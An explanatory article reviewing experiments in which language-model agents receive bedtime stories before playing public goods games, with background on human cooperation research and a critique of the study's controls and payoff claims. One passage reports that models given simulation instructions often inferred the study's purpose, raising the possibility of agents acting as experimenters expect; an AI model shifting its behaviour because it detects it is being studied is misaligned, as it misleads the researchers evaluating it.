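# Shared stories as a way to make language-model agents cooperate

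## Public goods games, priming and the idea that shared stories make groups cooperate

A language-model agent is a language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots) that receives a role and information in text and repeatedly chooses actions. Groups of these agents now work together and compete with one another, and they sometimes face social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. One proposal for making them cooperate, which researchers call narrative priming, is to give them a shared story before they start. The story goes into each agent's prompt, the text from which the model works, and does not tell the agent which move to make.

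The proposal draws on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that shared fictions let human strangers cooperate. Researchers have tested the idea on agents using the public goods game, which economists have run with human volunteers for decades.

### How a prompt affects a choice

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and the software draws the answer from those probabilities. Beyond what the model learned in training, an agent has only its prompt to go on. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each agent the rules of a game, its own recent history, anonymised records of the other players and a request for a decision with a justification. A sentence about payoffs and a sentence about a talking animal both affect the probabilities, and either can make "10" more likely than "0" when the agent states its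 contribution.

Small details can strongly affect what agents choose. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents chose between products on a screen, one of which the experimenters had preselected. Against a baseline of 50%, agents took the preselected product about 92% of the time when the model answered without reasoning first, and about 86% of the time with reasoning on a high setting. This sensitivity makes an effect of stories plausible but doesn't establish it, because preselection, unlike a fable, points to one option.

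### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each of N players receives T tokens and decides how many of them, t, to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number m and divides the result equally among all the players, whatever each one paid. A player's payoff for the round is therefore

payoff = (T − t) + m × (sum of all contributions) ÷ N

The left-hand term is what the player kept, and the right-hand term is an equal share of the enlarged pool. The game is a social dilemma only if m is greater than 1, so that each contributed token raises the group's total payoff, and less than N, so that it lowers the contributor's own payoff.

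Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, who tried Harari's idea on language-model agents, gave each player 10 tokens and set the multiplier at 1.5. With four players, one round can go like this:

| What the players do | Pool after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 10 | 60 | 15 | – |
| Three contribute 10, one contributes 0 | 45 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
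| One contributes 10, three contribute 0 | 15 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | – | 10 |

Everyone prefers the top row to the bottom row, but the best result in the table, 21.25, goes to a free-rider, a player who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share of the pool.

Each contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens, which the four players split equally, so the contributor gets back 0.375 and loses 0.625, while the other three gain 1.125 between them. This loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player who keeps all 10 tokens always ends up with 6.25 more than if they had contributed them. They get 21.25 instead of 15 if the others contribute everything, and 10 instead of 3.75 if the others contribute nothing. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own tokens should therefore contribute nothing, whatever they expect the others to do.

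If the multiplier is fixed, the conflict between individual and group interest grows with group size. Großmann and colleagues also ran groups of 16 and 32, where a contributed token returns about 0.094 and 0.047 to its giver, respectively, while full cooperation still earns each agent 15.

### Repetition, and why contributions usually fall

When the game lasts several rounds, contributing can earn a player more than free-riding, because the others can stop contributing in response to a free-rider. Suppose three players contribute everything until somebody free-rides, and nothing after that. Over five rounds, a fourth player who always contributes collects 75 tokens. One who free-rides from the start collects 21.25 tokens in the first round and 10 in each of the other four, for a total of 61.25.

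The same player could earn more, however, by contributing for four rounds and free-riding in the fifth, leaving with 81.25. If everybody expects this, nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round. Contributing in the fourth round then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, point out that on this reasoning rational, selfish players who know the number of rounds would contribute nothing. Großmann and colleagues take the looser view that no strategy is provably best before the final round. The two views differ on whether a player can count on the others to reason all the way back to the first round, and real players mostly don't reason that far.

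Many people instead practise conditional cooperation, contributing more when others do and less when they do not. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured it in 140 students in Zurich. Each student had 20 tokens and filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. By this measure 55% were conditional cooperators. Another 23% entered zero throughout, 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them again, and the rest fitted no pattern. (A simpler measure, which *The determinants of trust* applies to representative samples in six OECD countries, is the slope of a line through such a table: 1 for a player who matches any increase by others in full, 0 for one who ignores it.)

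The same students played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter say this happened because most conditional cooperators are imperfect, giving somewhat less than they expect from others. Contributions can fall this way even without free-riders. If every member of a group gives nine-tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens falls to about 6.6 by the fifth round.

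Burton-Chellew and Guérin dispute this account. They think many players start out confused about the payoffs and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. To separate the two explanations, they varied the feedback that 616 participants in Lausanne received over nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% among players who saw their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their partners' contributions. The second decline was not significantly faster than the decline with no feedback, although disappointment with other people should have had its strongest effect in that group. Before the main game, 82% of participants had contributed to a pool shared with computer players, even though no other person would benefit.

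The decline is well established. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin compare 237 published games and report an average fall of 2.4 percentage points a round. Players' dispositions also change during repeated play. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found that a significant fraction of conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and that the opposite change was rare. The dispute matters for experiments on agents because a high contribution may reflect concern for the group, a calculation about later rounds, or a misreading of the rules, and the number of tokens contributed does not by itself distinguish them.

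### Harari's hypothesis

In *Why humans run the world*, Harari (2015) argues that only humans cooperate flexibly with countless strangers, because they can invent fictions, spread them and believe in the same ones. Bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with individuals they know. Money is the clearest example of a shared fiction. A dollar bill has no value in itself, yet a stranger will accept it in exchange for bananas as long as both parties believe the story about its worth. Harari puts nations and human rights in the same category. In *Sapiens*, Harari adds that people can change how they cooperate by changing the story, as in France in 1789, when the population switched almost overnight from believing in the divine right of kings to believing in the sovereignty of the people.

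This account describes large societies over long periods, which is a big step from a five-round game. The dollar also creates different incentives from a public goods game. Someone who accepts dollars because everyone else does has nothing to gain by refusing them. Anthropologists and economists call this a coordination problem, in which people want to act together and lack only the assurance that others will do their part. A shared story can supply that assurance. In a single round of a public goods game, assurance alone gives a selfish player no reason to contribute, because the player loses 0.625 of each token contributed, however confident everyone is.

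A story would have to do more there. It might lead players to value the group's total and not just their own. Or it might work through conditional cooperators, who are more willing to give when they expect others to give. There seems to be room for that second effect among people. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk ran a cooperation experiment with more than 100,000 participants in 125 countries. *Homo cooperans* (2026), Frankfurt School's summary of the study, reports that people systematically underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. A story that corrected this pessimism could raise contributions without making anyone less selfish.

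Harari does not present cooperation as good in itself. He points out in the same article that prisons and concentration camps are also systems of mass cooperation.

### Storytelling and cooperation among people

The best-known field evidence comes from the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines. For *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) asked three elders for the stories they normally tell and recorded four over three nights. All four conveyed a norm about living together. In one, the male sun and the female moon fight over who will light the sky, find they are equally strong, and agree to split the day between them. The researchers also sorted 89 stories from seven forager societies by subject, and about 70% concerned social behaviour.

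They then tested whether storytelling was linked to actual sharing. In 18 camps, 297 people named the best storytellers they lived with, and 290 played a game with rice. Each player received up to about ten tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice (roughly a meal), and decided in private whether to keep each token or give it to a particular camp-mate. Players kept 62.6% on average. Camps with more highly rated storytellers gave more away. After adjustment for camp size, kinship and municipality, a rise of one percentage point in the average share of nominations per person was associated with 2.2 percentage points more rice donated. The 95% interval is wide, as expected with 18 camps, running from about 0.5 to 3.8 points.

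Smith and colleagues call their findings largely correlational. Camps that already get on well may tell more stories, and the study measured people's reputations for storytelling, not how often they told stories or which ones. The rice game also isn't a public goods game, because what a player gives isn't multiplied. Skilled storytellers had about twice the odds of others of being chosen as future camp-mates, and a reputation for storytelling had a stronger effect on this choice than one for fishing or hunting. This fits the idea that people benefit from living with storytellers, though entertainment would also explain it. To test whether stories cause cooperation, Smith and colleagues suggested priming experiments in which some people hear a cooperative story before a task that calls for cooperation.

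*Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, a Dutch experiment on nuclear power, comes close to that. It compares contributions to a public good after exposure to a narrative with contributions in two control sessions. People in the narrative session contributed 77% of their endowment, against 65% and 67% in the controls, and both differences are statistically significant. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation across camps. But nuclear power was a live political question for these participants, and the narrative may have persuaded them as an argument would, so the result is weaker evidence about a folk tale with no bearing on the decision.

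### Priming, framing, nudging and instruction

An experimenter can try several ways of getting players to put more tokens in the pool, and writers on language models do not always distinguish between them.

Priming exposes a player to some material before a decision without changing how the decision is described. Drouvelis, Metcalfe and Powdthavee (2015), in *Can Priming Cooperation Increase Public Good Contributions?*, used a word-search puzzle. Half of their 150 participants searched for words such as "teamwork", "share" and "trust", and the other half for neutral words such as "turtle" and "corkscrew". Everyone then played one round of a public goods game in groups of three. Contributions averaged 7.17 out of 20 tokens (about 36%) after the cooperative puzzle and 4.99 (about 25%) after the neutral one. The result is fragile, because its p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test and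 a two-sided test would miss the usual 5% threshold. Participants may also have guessed the puzzle's purpose, a possibility that Drouvelis and colleagues raise and try to control for.

Framing, by contrast, changes how the decision is described but keeps the choices and payoffs the same. A researcher might call the pool a village well or an investment fund, or give the game a new title, as in well-known experiments with human players. A nudge changes how the options are presented, for example by filling in "10" as a default contribution that the player can change. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tests the effects of defaults, suggestions and highlighting on language models. A plain instruction tells the agent what to do, such as "contribute everything".

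These boundaries are less firm for a language model than for a person, since all of these interventions are text in the same prompt. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports experiments that measured how much probability a pre-filled choice attracted in two games. The default attracted less when the wording presented it as something the agent was permitted to accept, and more when the wording was closer to an instruction. The wording mattered more than which model was answering. A story can likewise become more like an instruction, depending on the sentence that introduces it. Großmann and colleagues concede that anyone who wants a particular strategy from an agent could simply ask for it. They study what happens when nobody asks, because agents at work will encounter plenty of text that its writers never meant as a command.

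### The replication record of social priming

The term "priming" has a troubled history. Psychologists distinguish semantic priming, in which reading "nurse" makes a person quicker to recognise "doctor", from social priming, in which exposure to a cue supposedly changes behaviour. In a famous example of social priming, people walked more slowly after reading words about old age.

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2024), Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. A close replication follows the original procedure as exactly as possible. Only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction. Of the 18 replications whose team included an original author, 12 succeeded, while none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in the independent replications was 0.002 standard deviations, which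 is effectively zero. The replication rate is much higher in social science in general, where 151 of 274 claims (55%) held up in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues corrected for publication bias and still concluded that social priming is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that no correction works reliably on a badly biased literature. If the effect is real, it is also hard to explain why none of the independent teams replicated it. The word-search experiment takes its method from social priming research, so it deserves the same caution.

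None of this settles what a story does to a language model. A story in a prompt stays there word for word at every decision unless the software removes it, whereas people start to forget a word puzzle once they finish it. Models also respond strongly to word-level priming, and *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites evidence that they are at least as susceptible to it as people are. But repetition affects models and people differently. In *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), 40 English speakers sorted words into living and non-living things, and seeing a word again always helped them, though less as the gap between repetitions grew. The size of the gap made no difference in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and repetition got in the way in some instruction-tuned models.

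## Groups in which every agent gets the same bedtime story

Großmann and colleagues, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published their experiment in May 2025. They gave every agent in a group the same short text, had the group play a five-round public goods game and counted the tokens contributed to the pool. Eight of the twelve texts were stories about cooperation and four were controls. For each text, they ran 100 games at each group size (4, 16 and 32 agents). The researchers use "homogeneous" for a same-story group, meaning one whose members all receive the same text.

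### What the agents read

Every agent ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. It is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

Each agent received the rules and its text once, at the start of a game. The text came inside a fixed wrapper sentence, which begins "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story" and claims that the agent's mother read it every night. In each round, every agent contributed a whole number of tokens from 0 to 10 without seeing the others' choices. It then learned the group's total and its own payoff, so it could tell that somebody was holding back but not who. The agents exchanged no messages, so what Großmann and colleagues call "negotiation" took place entirely through the contributions.

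The researchers tried three settings for temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They report detailed results for the lowest, 0.6, and mention that the texts' effects differed more at the two higher settings.

Großmann and colleagues picked the eight cooperation stories ad hoc, aiming for some cultural variety, and summarized them. In a later version of the paper, they list each text's theme, origin, sentiment score from −1 (gloomy) to +1 (cheerful), and length in word pieces, the units into which a language model splits text.

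| Label | Theme | Origin | Length | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OldManSons | Strength through family unity | European folktale | 220 | −0.042 |
| Turnip | Every contribution matters | European folktale | 324 | 0.085 |
| Spoons | Mutual aid through sharing | European allegory | 867 | 0.145 |
| Teamwork | Combining strengths | Modern parable | 309 | 0.060 |
| Musketeers | Unity through alliance | French novel | 273 | 0.330 |
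| Peacemaker | Unity through dialogue | Iroquois legend | 256 | 0.404 |
| Soup | Pooling resources, generosity | European folktale | 285 | 0.075 |
| Odyssey | Resilience through wisdom and alliances | Greek epic | 322 | 0.150 |
| nsPlumber | Creative problem solving | Invented | 305 | 0.287 |
| nsCarrot | Curiosity and self-reward | Invented | 320 | 0.150 |
| maxreward | None | – | 10 | 0.300 |
| noinstruct | – | – | 0 | – |

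Several of the stories are familiar. In the fable of the old man and his sons, a father hands his quarrelling sons a bundle of sticks. None of them can break it, but once he unties the bundle they snap the sticks easily, one at a time. In the turnip tale, an old man cannot pull an enormous turnip out of the ground. His wife joins him, then their granddaughter, a dog and a cat, but the turnip doesn't move until a mouse helps too. In the allegory of the spoons, people at a table have spoons too long to reach their own mouths, and they starve until they start feeding one another.

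In these tales, helping is also the best thing for the helper, because if the mouse walks off, the turnip stays in the ground and the mouse gets none of it. A player who contributes nothing to a public goods game, however, still gets a share of what the others contribute. An agent that applied the moral of the tales to the game would overlook this incentive, which is what makes the game a dilemma.

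Two of the four controls contain no story. Agents in the "noinstruct" condition received only the rules, and those in "maxreward" received a one-line instruction to maximise their own reward. The other two controls, nsCarrot and nsPlumber, are "nonsensical" stories that supposedly lack a coherent theme. However, a later table gives each a theme, and problem solving is hardly a neutral one.

### Results for groups of four

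The researchers measured cooperation with a collaboration score, which is the number of tokens contributed in a game divided by the most that the group could have contributed:

collaboration score = (all contributions in all rounds) ÷ (agents × rounds × 10)

Four agents can give up to 200 tokens over five rounds, so a score of 0.55 means they gave 110. The table shows the average score for every text and how much of each contributed token its giver got back.

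| Text | 4 agents (0.375 back) | 16 agents (0.094 back) | 32 agents (0.047 back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maxreward | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| noinstruct | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| nsCarrot | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Odyssey | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| nsPlumber | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Soup | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Peacemaker | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Musketeers | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Teamwork | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
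| Spoons | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Turnip | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OldManSons | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Groups of four contributed a little over half of their tokens with no text and nearly all of them with the fable of the sticks (OldManSons). This left the agents better off, because the average member of a same-story group ends the five rounds with 50 + 25 × (collaboration score) tokens. That comes to about 64 tokens without a text and 74 with the fable, out of a possible 75.

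Chance does not explain gaps this large. Within a condition, the standard deviation across games was between 0.04 and 0.12, and each mean averages 100 games, so its standard error is a tenth of that. Großmann and colleagues resampled their games to get a 95% interval for the difference between every pair of texts. Most of the intervals exclude zero, though the researchers did not correct for testing 66 pairs at each group size. Some of the differences are too small to matter. With 32 agents, for example, the interval for OldManSons's advantage over Spoons is 0.0007 to 0.0098.

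These precise estimates apply only to the twelve texts tested. Playing 100 games with the same summary of the turnip tale gives a very good estimate of that summary's effect on Llama 3.1, but no information about how another folktale would do. The general claim that cooperative stories work better than nonsense rests on a comparison of eight stories with two. In groups of four, the nonsense stories came last and third from last among the ten. If the order were random, they would do that badly or worse in 2 of the 45 possible arrangements, or about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence, but much weaker than one would assume from the narrow intervals.

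If the rules told the agents when the game would end, the highest scores rule out the explanation that agents gave only to keep the others contributing until the last round. The papers do not report scores by round, but the overall scores set a minimum for the last one. A score of 0.96 over five rounds means that the group gave 4.8 rounds' worth of tokens. Even if every missing token was missing from the last round, the agents still gave about 80% of their tokens in that round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. For Turnip with 16 agents, the same calculation gives 95%. Planning ahead could explain some of the giving in groups with no text, where a score of 0.55 is possible even if the agents gave nothing in the last round.

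### Larger groups and smaller returns

With the multiplier still at 1.5, an agent lost about 0.91 tokens on each token it contributed in a group of 16 and 0.95 in a group of 32, compared with 0.625 in a group of 4. If everyone else in a group of 32 contributes everything for five rounds, an agent that contributes nothing collects about 123 tokens, compared with 75 if it also contributes everything.

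The agents hardly reacted as the groups grew, with OldManSons scoring 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97. All ten stories, including nonsense, scored higher with 32 agents than with 4, even though the return on a token was only an eighth as large.

The researchers' games don't show whether the stories made the agents care about the group. An agent that cared only about the group's total would behave as these agents did, because each contributed token adds 0.5 to that total whether there are 4 players or 32. But an agent that ignored the payoffs and chose a high number because of the story's mood would make the same choices in every game.

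The control groups favour the more mundane explanation, since their agents don't seem to work out what a token is worth. Agents under the maxreward instruction were told directly to look after themselves, yet in groups of 32 they gave away 51% of their tokens and got back less than a twentieth of each one. They gave 48% in groups of 4 and 38% in groups of 16, a pattern that no sensible response to the incentives would produce. Some of the giving may come from a loose reading of the instruction, since everyone's reward does go up if everyone contributes. Agents with no text gave 53% to 55% throughout, as one might expect from a model that picks a safe number near the middle of the range from 0 to 10.

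However, the agents gave less when the researchers planted a free-rider in the group, so the other players' behavior had some influence on them.

The researchers used a multiplier of 1.5 in every game. Changing it would separate concern for the group from indifference to payoffs. With a multiplier of 0.5, each contributed token reduces the group's total by half a token, so an agent that cared about the group would keep its tokens, while one that had merely absorbed a lesson about cooperating would still contribute. With a multiplier larger than the number of agents in the group, even a selfish agent should contribute everything, which would show whether the maxreward agents can work out which choice earns them the most.

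In the later version, Großmann and colleagues write that their results challenge the standard assumption that cooperation breaks down in larger groups. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of a large group have little reason to contribute to a shared good. But Olson was writing about people who differ from one another and weigh their own costs and benefits. Thirty-two agents with the same model and the same prompt are more like thirty-two draws from a single distribution. Adding more of them lowers the return on a token but adds no new kind of player, so if the return has little effect on the model's choices, group size should have little effect either. The researchers want tests with larger populations before anyone relies on the result.

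### The nonsense stories and the wrapper

Großmann and colleagues write that the nonsense stories and the maxreward instruction yielded notably lower collaboration. That is true relative to the turnip and bundle-of-sticks stories, but both nonsense stories raised cooperation at every group size compared with no text.

In groups of four, the eight cooperation stories averaged 0.86, which is 0.31 above the groups with no text. The two nonsense stories, about a plumber and a carrot, averaged 0.69, or 0.14 above. The nonsense stories thus produced nearly half the average gain of the cooperation stories, and about half in the larger groups. One nonsense story, nsPlumber, did at least as well as the Odyssey at all three group sizes, so the later paper's statement that meaningful stories "consistently outperform baselines" is not quite right.

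Something other than a cooperative message must be affecting the agents, and the wrapper around the story is an obvious candidate. It casts the model as someone who grew up with a mother and a nightly story, and it states that the story affects how this person behaves. Bedtime stories in the model's training data presumably tend to end with a lesson about kindness or sharing, so a model continuing a text with this opening might become more generous whatever story follows. The agents given no text did not see the wrapper either.

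It is also possible that the nonsense stories carry a mildly constructive message of their own, or that any 300-word piece of fiction draws the model away from the rules and towards the kind of text in which characters are nice to each other. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because no reported condition used the wrapper without a story, or a story without the wrapper. Putting the wrapper around non-fiction text, such as a recipe or a bus timetable, would also have been informative.

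A story's content may matter as well as its wrapper. The researchers mention preliminary results in which agents given stories about self-care instead of teamwork played much as they did under the maxreward instruction. If those stories came in the same wrapper, content can cancel whatever the wrapper adds. But the researchers give no numbers, and nsCarrot, whose listed theme includes self-reward, moved agents in the opposite direction.

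The experiment also lacks a plain instruction to cooperate. The only direct instruction it tested discouraged cooperation and had a modest effect, lowering the score from 0.55 to 0.48 in groups of four. These data therefore can't show whether a fable works better than an instruction such as "please contribute generously." The best stories scored 0.96, so an instruction could hardly have produced more cooperation, but it might have produced just as much, in which case the story would be unnecessary.

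Similar doubts hang over much of the research that puts language models into simulated societies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, reviewed such studies and reran five of them. One had reported that agents show confirmation bias when fake news spreads among them. Its prompt told the agents that humans often have this bias and that they should show it as well. With that passage in place, 56% of agents ended up believing the fake news, and without it 33% did. In an expanded version of the review, six language models acted as auditors and flagged about half of all the instructions as steering the agents too much. (Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human judges.)

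The bedtime wrapper is milder than the passage on confirmation bias because it does not mention the behaviour the researchers hope to see. But the agent is still told to expect an influence, and the story then indicates the direction of that influence.

Zhou and colleagues also raise the problem that models may recognize what a simulation is for. Given the instructions from 32 papers, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 correctly inferred the simulation's purpose in 53% of cases. People who guess the purpose of an experiment often do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect, and a model may do something comparable. The purpose does not seem hard to guess when a textbook public goods game follows a fable about cooperation.

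An engineer who needs cooperative agents may not care if the story works by tipping the model off. But Großmann and colleagues are more interested in text that steers agents by accident. The wrapper in the bedtime experiment tells agents that the story influences their behaviour. A story that an agent comes across in the middle of a long document has no such label, so the experiment gives little idea of what that story would do.

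### Length, mood and vocabulary

The cooperation stories also differ from one another in ways unrelated to cooperation. Großmann and colleagues concede they did not control for emotional tone or complexity. Their later table allows a rough check of some alternative explanations.

Story length explains very little of the difference in scores. nsCarrot, the Odyssey and the turnip tale are 320, 322 and 324 tokens long, but groups of four given these stories scored 0.66, 0.71 and 0.95 respectively. The shortest story did best, and the longest, which is almost four times as long, did nearly as well.

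Cheerfulness does not explain the ranking either. OldManSons is the only text with a negative sentiment score. Across the ten stories, the correlation between sentiment and collaboration in groups of four is about −0.34. The more cheerful stories therefore did slightly worse, if anything, but with only ten texts a correlation of that size could easily be chance. An automatic sentiment score is a crude measure of a story's mood, but there is no sign here that cheerful stories made the agents give more.

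A story's resemblance to the game does not predict its score well. Soup is surely the story closest to a public goods game. Its theme is pooling resources, and in the usual telling each villager adds something to a common pot and everyone eats. Yet Soup scored 0.77, second lowest of the eight, while a fable about sticks came first. The Odyssey came last, which is less surprising because its hero loses all his companions before he gets home.

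Vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers point out that the stories that encourage cooperation are full of words about teamwork. A model might respond to words like "together" and "share" whatever the plot. In the later version, Großmann and colleagues describe a first test of this, in which they removed the narrative structure and context and kept only the words. Agents still played cooperatively, but the effect seemed weaker than with the full story. The researchers call this result preliminary, give no figures and ask for more rigorous tests.

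If the finding holds up, the words account for part of the effect and something about the complete text adds to it. That something may be the message rather than the narrative, because taking a story apart destroys both. A jumble of "sons", "sticks" and "break" no longer conveys that people are stronger together. A fairer comparison would be a short essay that argued for the same moral in the same vocabulary, without characters or events. If the essay worked as well as the fable, stories as such would have no special effect on these agents, and Harari's emphasis on fiction would not apply to them.

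### A story that nobody knows is shared

In the same-story games, every group shared a text, and the groups differed in what that text said. Groups given the maxreward instruction gave the least at all three group sizes, although they shared a text just as completely as the groups given the turnip tale. These games show that some texts make agents give more than others do. Großmann and colleagues summarise their result by saying that common stories improve collaboration, but any evidence that sharing matters has to come from groups with mixed stories.

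The experiment also differs from the idea behind it. In Harari's account, a shared fiction works because people know, or trust, that others believe it too. But the prompt, as the researchers describe it, does not tell agents that the other players heard the same bedtime story, and the agents had no way to ask. An agent that read about the turnip therefore had no grounds to conclude that its partners had read about it too and would probably help. It could only learn that they were being generous from the totals after the first round.

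The games don't tell agents that the others have the same story, so they leave out the part of Harari's theory in which people cooperate because they expect others who share their story to cooperate too. They test only whether a text makes each agent more willing to give, in groups of 4, 16 or 32. A much closer test would be easy to run by telling agents that everyone in the group grew up with the same story. The theory would gain support if contributions then rose further, and rose less when agents were told that the others had heard a different story.

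### The researchers' interpretation and later versions

Großmann and colleagues are more cautious about the cause than their title suggests. They do not take the experiments as evidence of human-like priming, and they warn against reading human motives into the agents. They think the responses probably reflect statistical patterns in the training data. A fable may resemble texts the model saw in training and activate related patterns, so that a generous number becomes the likely continuation. They also wonder whether later training on human ratings, which teaches a model to give answers people approve of, left it ready to be helpful at the slightest hint. A version of the model without that training would be a natural comparison.

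The caution is justified, and it also limits what we can learn about Llama from the human research. The poor replication record of social priming is no reason to doubt that these prompts change Llama's choices, since the effect is large and anyone can rerun the games. The result with Llama is also not evidence that priming works in people.

Later versions have not filled in the missing conditions. Großmann and colleagues presented a revised paper at a conference on networks and games in Bilbao in October 2025. It uses the same model and twelve texts as the May version, and its same-story scores are identical. The new material concerns agents that belong to several pools at once. In an abstract for another conference, Großmann and colleagues list the same eight stories and four controls. On the accompanying poster, they name a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and report near-perfect collaboration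 with cooperative stories, but give no scores. They still list replication with other models as future work.

The missing tests would be quick and easy to run. The researchers have published their code, which can run other models, and they report that 370,400 calls to the model took 41 hours. Testing one new control text in groups of four needs 100 games of 20 decisions each, which would take less than 15 minutes of computing at that rate.

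The change of model could matter more than the poster suggests. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, agents based on Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, or about 94%, without a story. That game lasted 15 rounds and let agents reward and punish one another, so the figure is not directly comparable with Llama 3.1's 55% without a story. But it does show that Llama models don't always start with low contributions. If Llama 3.3 contributes as much in the plain game, a bedtime story could hardly raise contributions further, and near-perfect collaboration would not be evidence that the story had an effect.

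## Groups with different stories, a free-rider or several pools

Großmann and colleagues also ran games in which the agents read different texts, to test whether it matters that a story is shared. In one further test they planted an agent that never contributes, and in another they let agents divide their tokens among several pools. They conclude that giving agents different stories "reverses" the benefit of common ones, and that agents primed for self-interest prevail. Those agents did earn the most, but the mixed groups seem to have contributed about as much in total as the same-story groups, so "reverses" is misleading.

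### Mixed-story groups

Groups of four again played five rounds with a single pool. Each agent received one of the same twelve texts at random, so an agent given a cooperation story could play with one told to maximise its own reward (maxreward).

The versions of the paper differ on how many games were played and how stories were assigned. In May 2025, Großmann and colleagues described 400 trials "per narrative combination". There are 495 ways to pick four different texts from twelve, so this would have taken about four million calls to the model, but they report 370,400 for the whole project. In the October version, they give a total of 400 games, which fits the reported number of calls and makes about 133 agents per text. They also say that the agents in a group received distinct stories, whereas the May description would allow two agents to draw the same one.

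The table compares the reported payoffs with what agents earn when they all have the same text. The researchers report the collaboration scores but not the payoffs in the same-story column, which are calculated here as 50 + 25 × score.

| Text | Same-story group (calculated) | Mixed group (reported) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| maxreward | 62.00 | 90.87 | +28.87 |
| noinstruct | 63.75 | 73.75 | +10.00 |
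| nsCarrot | 66.50 | 70.66 | +4.16 |
| nsPlumber | 68.00 | 68.38 | +0.38 |
| Soup | 69.25 | 68.24 | −1.01 |
| Odyssey | 67.75 | 68.21 | +0.46 |
| Teamwork | 72.75 | 67.11 | −5.64 |
| Peacemaker | 71.00 | 66.29 | −4.71 |
| Musketeers | 71.25 | 65.49 | −5.76 |
| Turnip | 73.75 | 65.22 | −8.53 |
| Spoons | 72.75 | 64.43 | −8.32 |
| OldManSons | 74.00 | 63.61 | −10.39 |
| Average | 69.40 | 69.36 | −0.04 |

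Agents given the fable of the bundle of sticks (OldManSons) did best when they played one another but worst in mixed groups. There they earned 63.61 tokens, almost exactly what agents without any text earn when they play one another, so exploitation cancelled the whole benefit of the fable for them.

Anyone choosing a text for their own agent therefore faces a social dilemma too. Each agent earns 74 tokens if everyone picks the fable, but only 62 if everyone picks the selfish instruction. In a mixed population, agents given the selfish instruction earn 27 tokens more than agents given the fable. Even the exploited agents in that population earn slightly more than 62.

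### Why the ranking reverses

All the agents in a group receive the same share of the pool, so their payoffs in any round differ only by how much they kept. If one agent contributes 10 tokens and another contributes 3, the second ends the round with 7 more. Any text that makes an agent give more than its partners therefore also makes it earn less than they do, regardless of the story's subject or the model used.

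The same holds in other games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a collective-risk dilemma, in which six players pay into a pool over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the pool misses a target. The paper proves that a player who contributes less than another in the same group has the higher expected payoff, unless missing the target makes the loss certain.

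The reversed ranking would therefore have appeared even if no agent had changed its behaviour. A reversal would be more interesting if story-primed agents gave less because their partners had read something else. Großmann and colleagues write that collaboration declines in mixed groups, but for these games they report only payoffs, not how much agents gave.

Total contributions can be calculated from the payoffs, because each contributed token adds half a token to the group's earnings. If the twelve texts came up equally often, the average payoff of 69.36 implies a collaboration score of 0.774, close to the average of 0.776 over the twelve same-story conditions. Random assignment would make some texts slightly more common than others, but with 1,600 agents this should shift the estimate by only about 0.01. Mixing the texts therefore transferred tokens from contributors to free-riders and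 left total cooperation about the same. The average payoff was well above the 50 tokens each agent would have ended with if none had contributed, so these games don't fit the claim on Großmann and colleagues' later poster that cooperation "collapses" in mixed groups.

The payoffs also give a rough idea of which agents changed their behaviour. Suppose that each agent in a mixed group gives exactly what agents with its text give among themselves. Its expected payoff is then

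50 − 0.625 × (its own contributions) + 1.125 × (the average contributions of a partner)

The predicted payoff for OldManSons is about 63 tokens, which is what those agents got. The prediction is within four tokens of the reported payoff for eleven of the twelve texts. The agents that read the fable apparently kept giving nearly everything, and their partners kept the difference.

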